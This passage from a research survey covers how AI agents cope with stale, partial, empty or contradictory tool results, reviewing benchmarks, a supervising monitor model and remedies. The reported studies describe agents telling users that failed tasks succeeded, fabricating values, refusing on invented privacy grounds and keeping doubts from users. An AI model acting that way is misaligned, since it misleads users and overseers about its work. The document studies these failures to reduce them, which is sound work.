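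Six models first completed a task with one version and then a similar task with either the same version or the other one. A comparison group did only the second task. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, for example stating that priority runs from 1 to 4 without saying which end is highest. Agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with outdated experience.

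With complete documentation, newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The 49% comes from tests in which the agent's tool definition already listed the new fields or values. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user it had done the task.

The agents with experience had mostly stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before their first attempt to change anything, whether or not their experience was valid. One model wrote that it could search again but "already" knew the format. Agents with outdated experience did worse with more practice, succeeding in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task and 26% after ten. The problem was smaller but still appeared when agents kept their experience in memory files, retrieved notes or reusable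 scripts instead of in the conversation.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience:

- Version numbers and a notice that the service had been updated raised success from 46% to only 50%.
- An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when it was part of the user's request. In the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), the same instruction lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it in the earlier task but rarely in the final one.
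- An instruction to read back what the service had stored, and correct any mistake, raised success to 91%.

When the documentation was incomplete, agents told to read it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 23% without the instruction. Telling them to read back the stored data still raised success to 69%. Agents given this second instruction needed 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for agents with valid experience.

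Agents may be more likely to check information when they have more actions available for checking. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing an outdated constraint. Agents that could use two of their six actions for verification rarely consulted the source record, while those that could use four consulted it in 88.7% of cases.

These results come from small artificial services, short tasks and a simple harness. They also depend on how researchers create the agents' earlier experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step and succeeded in 88% of final tasks. A test that uses such histories could miss most of the problem.

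### Changes between the check and the action

Even a correct, recent result can become stale before the agent acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Querying again just before acting reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If a fare changes every 4 hours on average and the agent needs 30 seconds to book after checking, the risk that the fare changes in those 30 seconds is about 0.2%. If the fare changes every minute on average, the risk is 39%. The service can eliminate this risk by checking and acting in one step, for example by accepting a maximum price with the booking and refusing to charge more.

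*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when the world changes during a task. In each of its 227 tasks, which take place in simulated services, a trigger alters the situation partway through so that the original plan no longer works. A ticket price might change while the agent is buying the cheapest flight, or a road on a delivery route might close. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent must recognise this and tell the user.

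The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues also ran four models on versions of the tasks without the triggers, and all four did better. Models did fairly well when a time window expired, but poorly when one failure caused others.

A common mistake was to carry on with the old plan after the change. In one run, the agent kept trying a blocked route instead of checking the state of the roads. Unlike an agent reading from an old cache, it had evidence that something was wrong, because its calls kept failing. Other agents noticed a problem but misjudged its cause, or changed their plan without checking whether the new one had worked. The 35.39% reflects all these difficulties, so it doesn't measure how often agents acted on outdated information.

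Giving the models more attempts helped, but even with eight tries per task, the best one solved fewer than half. Outside a simulation, an agent often can't try again, because its first attempt may have done something irreversible, such as buying a ticket. Training also helped. Hui and colleagues edited example runs so that, among other things, the agent rechecked the current state after a change before continuing. Training on these examples and further reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.57% to 27.17%, still below the best of the larger models.

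## Partial and empty results

Every row in a partial result can be correct and the agent's answer still wrong, because the question is usually about all the records and the result holds only some of them. Suppose a store made ten sales and a tool returns the first five with no notice that more exist. The harm depends on what the agent concludes from those five:

| Conclusion from five of the ten sales | Effect of the missing rows |
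|---|---|
| "At least one sale was above $5,000" | Still true |
| "Total revenue was $12,000" | Too low |
| "The largest sale was $6,100" | Correct or too low |
| "The average sale was $2,400" | Correct, too high or too low |
| "No sale went to Canada" | May be false |

Knowing how much data is missing often isn't enough to correct the answer. In the example from Kaynar and colleagues, half of the rows added up to $32,000, about two-thirds of the true total of $48,750. Doubling that figure would have given $64,000, which is too high by nearly as much as the original was too low.

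Looking up a single record can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my booking", and the tool returns only the first match. The agent sees one booking whether the user has one or several. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) argues that an agent with such a tool should ask the user every time. If the tool returns every match, or one match with the total count, the agent needs to ask only when there is more than one booking.

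### An experiment with half-read data

Kaynar and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a test environment called RetryRealistic to study what agents do after a tool fault. It gives the agents eight tools, including a file reader, a database query tool, a calculator and a restricted command line. Of the nine types of fault, three are transient (a timeout, a network error and a locked database) and clear on half of all retries, while the other six persist.

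The partial-data fault, one of those six, usually cuts a reply short, and repeating the call returns degraded data again. For web requests it rescales the numbers in the reply, so the results for this fault cover both missing rows and altered values.

The four agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each attempted the 30 tasks three times under every compatible fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. The table gives the outcomes for six of the nine faults. Fabrication rates for the other three were between 11.1% and 13.9%.

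| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

All four agents fabricated more with partial data than with any other fault. The 38.3% figure probably understates the effect, because the fault altered the data in only about 223 of the 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the tool call that the fault targeted, or the fault could not degrade the reply, for example because it was a single row.

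Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variance has other sources, presumably the tasks and chance. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4 (19.0% against 5.5%), though it answered correctly almost as often (62.9% against 67.6%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

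The nine faults differ in more than the data they return. A permission error, for example, blocks a file outright, and agents rarely found another way to the answer. To isolate the effect of the data, Kaynar and colleagues ran a further test on 27 tasks in which the fault always struck the same call with the same persistence. Only the content of the reply changed:

| Content of the reply | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
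|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

When the reply openly denied access, agents fabricated less than they did with partial data and more often found another route to the correct answer. The rate of honest failure barely changed. An empty result was almost as safe as a denial, perhaps because these tasks gave the agents reason to expect data. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

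### Why agents accept partial data

Kaynar and colleagues argue that the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it, which they call silent ingestion. They favor this explanation over the possibility that agents fabricate under pressure, after repeated attempts to get the data have failed.

Their evidence comes partly from counting retries under persistent faults. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried three or more times. Partial-data runs inflate this gap. Partial data never produces a visible failure, so nearly all of those runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. Without them, the 20.7% would be about 15%.

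Counting how often agents repeated the faulty call itself is a more direct measure. The partial-data and malformed-output faults took effect in 609 runs. In 554 of these (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and it fabricated in 27.8% of those 554. The other 55 runs, which had more repeats, are too few to show whether repeating helps. Both faults persist, so another call would have returned faulty data anyway, and the agent needed a different source.

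When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 45.5%), so the extra fabrications replaced admissions of failure. Reasoning seems to have helped the agents recognise that they lacked an answer more than it helped them find one.

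An instruction to be honest helped only when the agent could see the fault. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. The fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors and from 13% to 7% when the tool required a login. When the data was partial, it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

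### A check against the rows received

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second model, the Monitor, that supervised the agent. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents used. Once an error had appeared in a run, the Monitor reviewed each later step and could send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that could not succeed. It then put the final answer through a series of checks:

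- Code searches the tool results for the answer's main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection for a missing value, because a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
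- In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 39 of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones.

The Monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But on partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it was 40.7% with a version that used only the code checks on final answers. The step-by-step supervision seldom started because only an error triggered it, and partial data doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the Monitor never acted.

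The code checks fail on missing rows for a simple mathematical reason. Let $R$ be the full set of rows, $S$ the rows the agent received, and $v(r)$ the revenue in row $r$. The agent reports

$$\hat{A} = \sum_{r \in S} v(r)$$

The check recalculates the same sum from the same rows, gets the same number and accepts the answer. The error is

$$A - \hat{A} = \sum_{r \in R \setminus S} v(r)$$

where $A$ is the true total and $R \setminus S$ is the set of missing rows. In the sales example the error is $16,750, and it depends entirely on rows that neither the agent nor the check has seen. A check can catch it only with some information about $R$, such as the expected number of rows or an invariant that a complete result would satisfy.

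None of the four agents ran on the strongest models of late 2026. The two Llama models date from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Stronger models may notice more clues that a result is partial, such as a gap in a sequence of order numbers, but they can't tell either when the result contains no clue.

### When the requested value is missing

An agent can still add up a sales table with half its rows missing, but if a reply breaks off before the one value the user wants, the agent has no value to report. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied this second case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as an account's balance or a product's stock. They forced the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call a tool, and every call returned the same unusable result. The right response was always to report that the retrieval had failed.

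They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning, or if it declined to answer for a false reason, such as a privacy policy that didn't exist. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool, according to its description, should have been able to answer. The overall rate was 14.1%, and it varied greatly with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
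|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A reply without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, an answer such as "the current balance is [REDACTED]" counts as fabrication, although the user can see that something is wrong. The 45.3% is therefore not a rate of invented balances.

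The 3.5% for cut-off replies is far below the 38.3% that Kaynar and colleagues found for partial data. The models and tasks differ, but the two results are consistent if agents mostly go wrong when the reply contains something that could pass for an answer. The zero for explicit failures contrasts with the Carnegie Mellon study, where agents still fabricated in 15.3% of runs after a permission error. The tasks in that study were longer and gave agents other data from which to build a wrong answer.

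When a tool returns nothing usable, an agent may falsely blame a policy or privacy rule, which *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) calls an unfaithful safety refusal. These refusals are easy to overcount, because a model that says it can't provide a field is telling the truth if the tool could never supply it. A human annotator checked ten such cases that the automatic judge had flagged, and confirmed none as unfaithful. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, Sethi and colleagues found unfaithful refusals in at most 1.74% of responses.

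Sethi and colleagues' remedy is a short instruction that makes the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Asking the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. They think the status line works better because it gives the model an approved alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the standard prompt of one of them, CrewAI, cut dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1% on questions held back for testing.

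The tool failed on all 1,024 questions, so the benchmark can't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject good results. The instruction probably wouldn't help when a tool returns half a sales table. It lists errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text as failures, but a model that doesn't know rows are missing would presumably write "OK".

### Empty results read as absence

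An empty result can mean that no record matches the query, that the service parsed the query incorrectly, or that the search didn't cover the place where the record is stored. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes formal contracts for business agents, warns against treating missing evidence as a "verified negative". For instance, an agent might report that there is no outage when it couldn't reach the monitoring data.

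How much an empty result proves depends on how likely a match was in the first place. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a matching record exists, and $m$ the probability that the search misses it if it does. If the search always comes back empty when there is no match, the probability that a record exists after an empty result is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

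Suppose a search misses an existing record one time in ten. If an agent searches for a rare item with a 10% chance of being in stock, an empty result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it searches for engineers in a large people database that is 99% likely to list some, an empty result still leaves a 91% chance that the database lists them, so the agent should suspect its query.

Models often fail to make this inference. When searches for engineers and other common groups failed in Li and colleagues' tests, models often told the user that no such people existed. The models noticed that something had gone wrong in only 12% of cases and never repaired it.

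Sometimes the agent can't know that the search was incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a working document archive whose search tool read at most the first million characters of each field. If a term first appeared after that point, the tool reported that the document didn't contain it. Another tool in the same archive returned at most ten results, and the code that prepared them for the model didn't have the total, so it couldn't warn the agent when there were more.

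An agent should limit its claims to what the tool examined. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies this rule to software that investigates records of agent runs. Checking every recorded tool call can establish that the agent never used a certain tool, but an exploratory search with no matches can't establish anything about content it didn't examine. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* implements a similar rule in software that labels each required piece of evidence as resolved, an empty match, a lookup error or stale. If anything is unresolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or refer the decision to a person. An empty match counts as proof of absence only if the contract for that source allows it, which depends on how complete the source is.

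These labels are hard to apply to a search engine. A database can report that a query failed, but a search tool doesn't detect when it has failed to find what the user needs, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out. The tool usually returns some documents, and the agent has to judge whether they contain the answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) let agents search normally but removed every document that supported the correct answer. All the models tested did worse than when they answered from memory without search. Even with four attempts per question, every score with the blocked search was below 10%. The agents could have disregarded the unhelpful results and kept their original answers, but the results often led them to wrong ones.

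Missing evidence also seems to influence agents less than a suspicious statement does. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld a record that an agent needed before acting. In one variant, the requester claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. That claim changed the agents' behaviour more than the absence of the record alone did.

### When the agent knows the result is incomplete

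Telling the agent that a result is incomplete helps, at least in programming tasks. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed 56,164 tool results from 600 runs of coding agents and found 518 with a notice that the harness had shortened the output. In 468 cases the notice also suggested what to do, such as narrowing the search, and agents narrowed it in their next step 76.9% of the time. The other 50 notices only marked the cut, and agents narrowed the search in their next step 44.0% of the time. The advice may not explain the whole difference, because the second group is small and its notices may have come from different situations.

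Narrowing a search is a good way to find one line of code, but an agent that needs a total or a complete list must read every page of results. Agents may seldom request the pages after the first. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined production logs from software that connects coding assistants to services such as project trackers and chat platforms. No agent in those logs requested the second part of a result that was too long to show at once.

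Some harnesses save long results to a file and give the model a preview or a table of contents. This avoids silent loss, but the agent still has to open the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested the approach with reports from a chemistry simulator, some more than 800,000 characters long. Agents that received a table of contents often did not open the report, even though it contained the evidence they needed.

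Long results may be rare overall but common in the tasks where completeness matters. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) replayed 864 recorded tool results through a harness that kept only the beginning of long outputs. This truncated the output of 2.5% of all calls but 50% of those that listed running processes. A developer who checked a random sample of calls could easily miss the problem, even though an agent looking for one faulty process would get an incomplete list half the time.

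### What a developer's own tests cover

*Honesty & Hallucinations* is an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its pre-release tests of the model. It says that when a task called for a capability the model didn't have, such as an unavailable tool, the model avoided inventing one in 84.8% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. When the prompt referred to missing context, the figures were 93.8% and 80.8%. Earlier models had often made up tool calls and results, as if a database had really run the query.

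These tests are easier in one respect than the sales example, because the model can compare the request with its list of tools or the text it was given. It can't make a similar check on a partial result unless the tool also supplies a count.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. The card also describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions in which another model probes the one under test and can simulate its tool results. The probing model could simulate a truncated table or an empty search, but the card's contents list no separate test of incomplete tool results. The audit's scores average over many kinds of scenario, so they don't show how often the model mistakes partial data for the whole.

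## Results that contradict each other or what the model knows

An agent may get one value from a tool and a different value for the same thing from another tool or from what the model learned in training. At least one of the values must be wrong, a clue that a single stale or partial result often doesn't give. The agent has to decide which value to believe, and it can trust a tool too much or too little.

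### Choosing between two tools

Some results only seem to contradict each other. One tool may quote a price with tax and the other without, or one may describe the morning flight and the other the evening flight. An agent should first check that both results refer to the same thing and the same point in time, and that they use the same units.

If they do, the better choice depends on how reliable each tool is. In an invented example, two tools report how many seats are left on a flight. The first tool is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The first returns 12 and the second returns 9. If exactly one of them is right, there are two possibilities:

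- The first tool is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
- The second tool is right and the first is wrong, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, compares the first possibility with the total of both. If $a$ is how often the first tool is right and $b$ how often the second is, then

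$$P(\text{first is right}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)} = \frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.04} \approx 0.83$$

The agent should prefer the first tool, but with less confidence than the usual 95%, because the disagreement is some evidence against both. Both tools could also return different wrong values, which adds at most 0.01 to the denominator and could lower the result to about 0.79. If the tools had agreed, the shared value would have been right at least 98.7% of the time.

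A 17% risk of error may be acceptable when a user is just curious, but probably not when the agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. In that case, the agent could consult a third source or tell the user that the two tools disagree. Agents rarely have accuracy figures like 95% and 80% for their tools, but they can estimate them from experience.

### When both tools copy one record

The calculation assumes that the tools make their mistakes independently. That assumption fails if two travel sites take their seat counts from the same airline database. If both copy it exactly, they always agree, even when the airline's record is wrong. If that record is right 95% of the time, the agent's answer is right 95% of the time whether it asks one site or both. Shared sources weaken voting among several tools for the same reason.

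If the two copies differ, at least one of them doesn't match the record. Suppose the first site matches it 98% of the time and the second 90%, again with independent mistakes. If exactly one matches, the same formula gives a probability of 0.84 that it is the first. The record must also be right, so the chance that the first site's number is correct is 0.84 × 0.95, or about 0.80. Comparing copies can never raise this chance above the 95% chance that the record is right.

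A timestamp may settle the question more easily than these probabilities, since two copies often differ because one is older. The agent could also query the airline directly to see which copy matches the airline's record, but this wouldn't show whether the record is right.

### Conflicts that an agent can resolve

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can resolve such conflicts. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, such as tracking an order or adding up the calories in a meal. Each task has a single correct answer and comes with small Python programs as tools. The researchers first made sure that the tools worked, then added one of five types of fault. They kept only tasks where the correct answer could still be reached.

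In the cross-source conflict tasks, the answer depends on several tools whose results may be incomplete, inconsistent or in different formats. The correct answer isn't necessarily the one that most tools support. The agent has to check that it has all the evidence, convert the results to a common form and resolve the contradictions.

Twelve models attempted the tasks. The table gives their accuracy for each type of fault, with means calculated from the published scores:

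| Fault | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software between agent and tool garbles the call | 12.7% | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Tools give conflicting or incomplete evidence | 13.7% | 31.9% | 46.0% |
| Tool crashes or times out | 17.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| Tool no longer matches its documentation | 29.1% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Result arrives in an unexpected format | 33.0% | 58.1% | 75.0% |

Conflicts were about as hard for the agents as outright crashes. But each type of fault appeared in different tasks, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. The prompts also required a bare value as the answer, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would have told a user about a conflict.

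To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues ran five models on a sample of 200 tasks covering all five faults. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points lower than with working tools. After a failure, the agent got another attempt with either a short hint describing the fault or ten extra rounds of interaction without a hint. Hints raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds.

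Tian and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with diagnosing the fault, since they could often recover once they had a description of it. Making more calls did little by itself. Across the twelve models in the main test, the ratio of calls to tools in a task correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.33).

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The standard prompt told agents without hints to retry each failed tool at most once, which may have kept them from using the extra rounds well. The hints also came from someone who knew the fault, and a deployed agent usually has no such help.

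### When a tool contradicts the model's own knowledge

A conflict can arise with only one tool, if its result contradicts something the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models in this situation with three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions, and another language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. The most plausible version used an answer that was once true or is easy to confuse with the true one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Two cruder versions used the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
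- **A sub-agent.** This is a second language model that does part of the work and reports back. Agents had to summarise documents, three at a time, from a set of 45 papers and novels, and the sub-agent supplied a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, for instance, said that the Transformer relies on convolution instead of attention.
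- **A code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running programs, and the tool altered every number the programs printed.

For the code executor, the alteration followed a formula. If $o$ is the correct output and $p$ the size of the error in percent, the altered output is

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $d$ is 1 or −1, so that the number grows or shrinks, and $s$ is 1 or −1, which keeps or flips its sign. With $p = 25$, a correct output of 200 becomes 250, 160, −250 or −160. The smaller errors had $p$ between 1 and 100, and the larger ones had $p$ between 101 and 10,000.

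The table gives averages over the 14 models. The adoption and override rates are for the more plausible alterations, meaning a believable wrong answer, a replaced claim or a smaller numerical error.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

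Cruder errors misled the agents less often, but still regularly. Agents adopted 12.6% of the unrelated search answers, 36.9% of the invented ones, 27.3% of the added claims and 24.5% of the larger numerical errors.

### Why the override rate matters more

The override rate is a better measure of misplaced trust than the adoption rate because it excludes questions the model couldn't answer on its own. For example, two hypothetical models each receive 100 wrong results and can answer 40 of the questions without help. The first adopts all 60 wrong results on questions it can't answer and 10 of the 40 on questions it can. The second adopts 30 of the 60 and all of the 40. Both have an adoption rate of 70%, but the first gives up only 10 of its 40 correct answers, an override rate of 25%, while the second gives up all 40, an override rate of 100%.

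An override isn't always unreasonable. A model may remember who holds an office, but it can't be sure that nobody has taken over since its training ended. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at facts that never change. The override rate on these, pooled across the models, was still 53.9%. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several named Albert II after seeing altered search results.

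The search test was also harsh because the agent couldn't expose the error by searching again. A single program rewrote every result to remove the correct answer, and the researchers dropped any result that still contained it. The agent may have mistaken several matching results for agreement among several sources.

The code executor is clearer evidence of overreliance, because the agents could often do the arithmetic themselves and could have tested the tool. Within each problem, it multiplied every printed number by the same factor, so a program that printed 1 would have revealed the fault. Rerunning the original program would have returned the same wrong answer.

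The four models from OpenAI's GPT family solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the tool but had override rates of 49.1% to 60.2%. On the same problems, the override rate was 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.7% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. Their rates were much higher with search, at 21.3% and 59.1% respectively, so a model that is rarely misled by one tool may still be misled often by another.

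Agents adopted obvious errors less often. They adopted 56.3% of the smaller numerical errors that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those that flipped it. They also adopted wrong results less often for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), perhaps because sums are easier to check without a tool.

### Other tasks and stronger models

Yang and colleagues also tested fewer models on tasks closer to practical use. The override rate was 47.3% on search questions that required several facts and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, altering the results of both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

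The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from multiple-choice questions about long documents that the agents saw only through a sub-agent's report. This figure probably overstates the problem. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly without the report in at least two of three attempts. A model guessing at random among four options would do that about 16% of the time, so some of the answers counted as known were presumably guesses.

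The smaller test of frontier models covered 90 of the search questions, each asked once with the tool and once without. Adoption was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%, below the main test's average of 56.4% but still at least a third of the questions they had answered correctly. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

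Agents can be much more likely to adopt a wrong value when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that the code executor returned, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. For web search and the sub-agent, the source made little difference. Models may have learned to treat a program's output as more accurate than their own arithmetic, which could explain the code executor result. However, the agents had no tool to call when the user supplied the number, so the source wasn't the only thing that changed.

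### Doubts that don't reach the user

An agent that adopts a wrong value can still do less harm if it tells the user about the conflict. Across the search and code tests, agents did so in 4.2% of the answers in which they adopted a wrong value. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of such search answers. Across both kinds of test, the other 13 models did so in 1.5% of such answers.

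The agents often expressed doubts before giving a wrong answer. In the runs where Qwen3-235B gave a plausible wrong result from the code executor as its final answer, it mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%. Most models also called the code executor more often when its results were wrong, which suggests that they were checking.

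The rates were much lower for GPT-5.4 Mini, which mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of such runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave out some doubts. The category is also broad, since a remark about formatting or rounding counts as a conflict.

Yang and colleagues then looked for signs of the error inside three open models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Each probe had to distinguish correct results from altered ones in runs where the model had accepted the result. A probe's score is the probability that it rates a random altered case as more likely to be altered than a random correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and these probes scored 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000.

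The probes can therefore separate correct from altered results almost perfectly using the models' activations, even when the final answer treats both alike. But the probes could have relied partly on how the numbers look, so this doesn't prove that the models recognise the altered ones as false. For example, the sum of two numbers with three decimal places normally has no more than three, but multiplying it by an arbitrary factor can add more.

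### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of remedy, starting with prompts. They added one of three instructions to the original prompt and ran six models:

- "Compare" asked the agent to weigh the result against what it already knew and against the constraints of the task.
- "Verify" asked it to seek independent evidence, such as with a different search query, if the result conflicted with what it knew.
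- "Disclose" asked it to report any conflict to the user and explain its choice.

The table gives accuracy when the tool works (higher is better) and the adoption rate when the tool returns a plausible wrong result (lower is better).

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
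| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced adoption the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools worked. Most of the accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with altered results, this model encountered the wrong answer in only 204 of 418 cases, compared with 381 under "verify". It may often have skipped the search and answered from memory.

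"Verify" reduced adoption for all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. It might work better in ordinary use, because the follow-up searches in the test also returned altered results. On the web, a second query has some chance of reaching a page with the right answer.

Labels on the search results helped a little when agents were told to take them into account. Some labels named a source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, and others gave a reliability rating. Agents still adopted 70.3% of the wrong answers labelled "low" reliability, compared with 74.9% of those labelled "high" and 75.4% of those without labels. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect.

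Further training of three open models on search tasks gave mixed results. The table shows the range of changes across the models, in percentage points. The first two methods train a model to imitate example runs. The third trains it to prefer, from a pair of responses to the same altered result, the one that resists it. The fourth is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the tool is right.

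| Training method | Accuracy when the tool works | Adoption of wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with correct results only | −11.0 to −1.2 | −6.1 to +12.1 |
| The same, plus examples of resisting wrong results | −8.9 to −2.2 | −4.5 to +9.7 |
| Preference pairs | −1.7 to −0.2 | −4.8 to −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 to +0.2 | −2.5 to +2.4 |

Only training on preference pairs lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the drop was small enough to be chance. The training sets had just 258 example runs and 327 preference pairs, so larger ones might do better. A fifth method trained a smaller Gemma model to match another model's output. It didn't lower adoption, and it reduced the model's accuracy when the tool results were correct from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

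The last remedy was steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. Yang and colleagues computed the average difference between activations after altered and correct results in the code tests, then added a multiple of that difference during new runs. A small multiple lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with altered results from 23% to 29%, and the model still solved every problem when the tool worked. A multiple four times as large cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with a working tool fell to 10%.

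The other two models gained little. For Gemma 4 31B, the same small amount of steering lowered accuracy with altered results from 17% to 7%, while steering in the opposite direction raised it. The added difference is therefore not a simple control for how much a model trusts its tools.

### Ignoring a correct but surprising result

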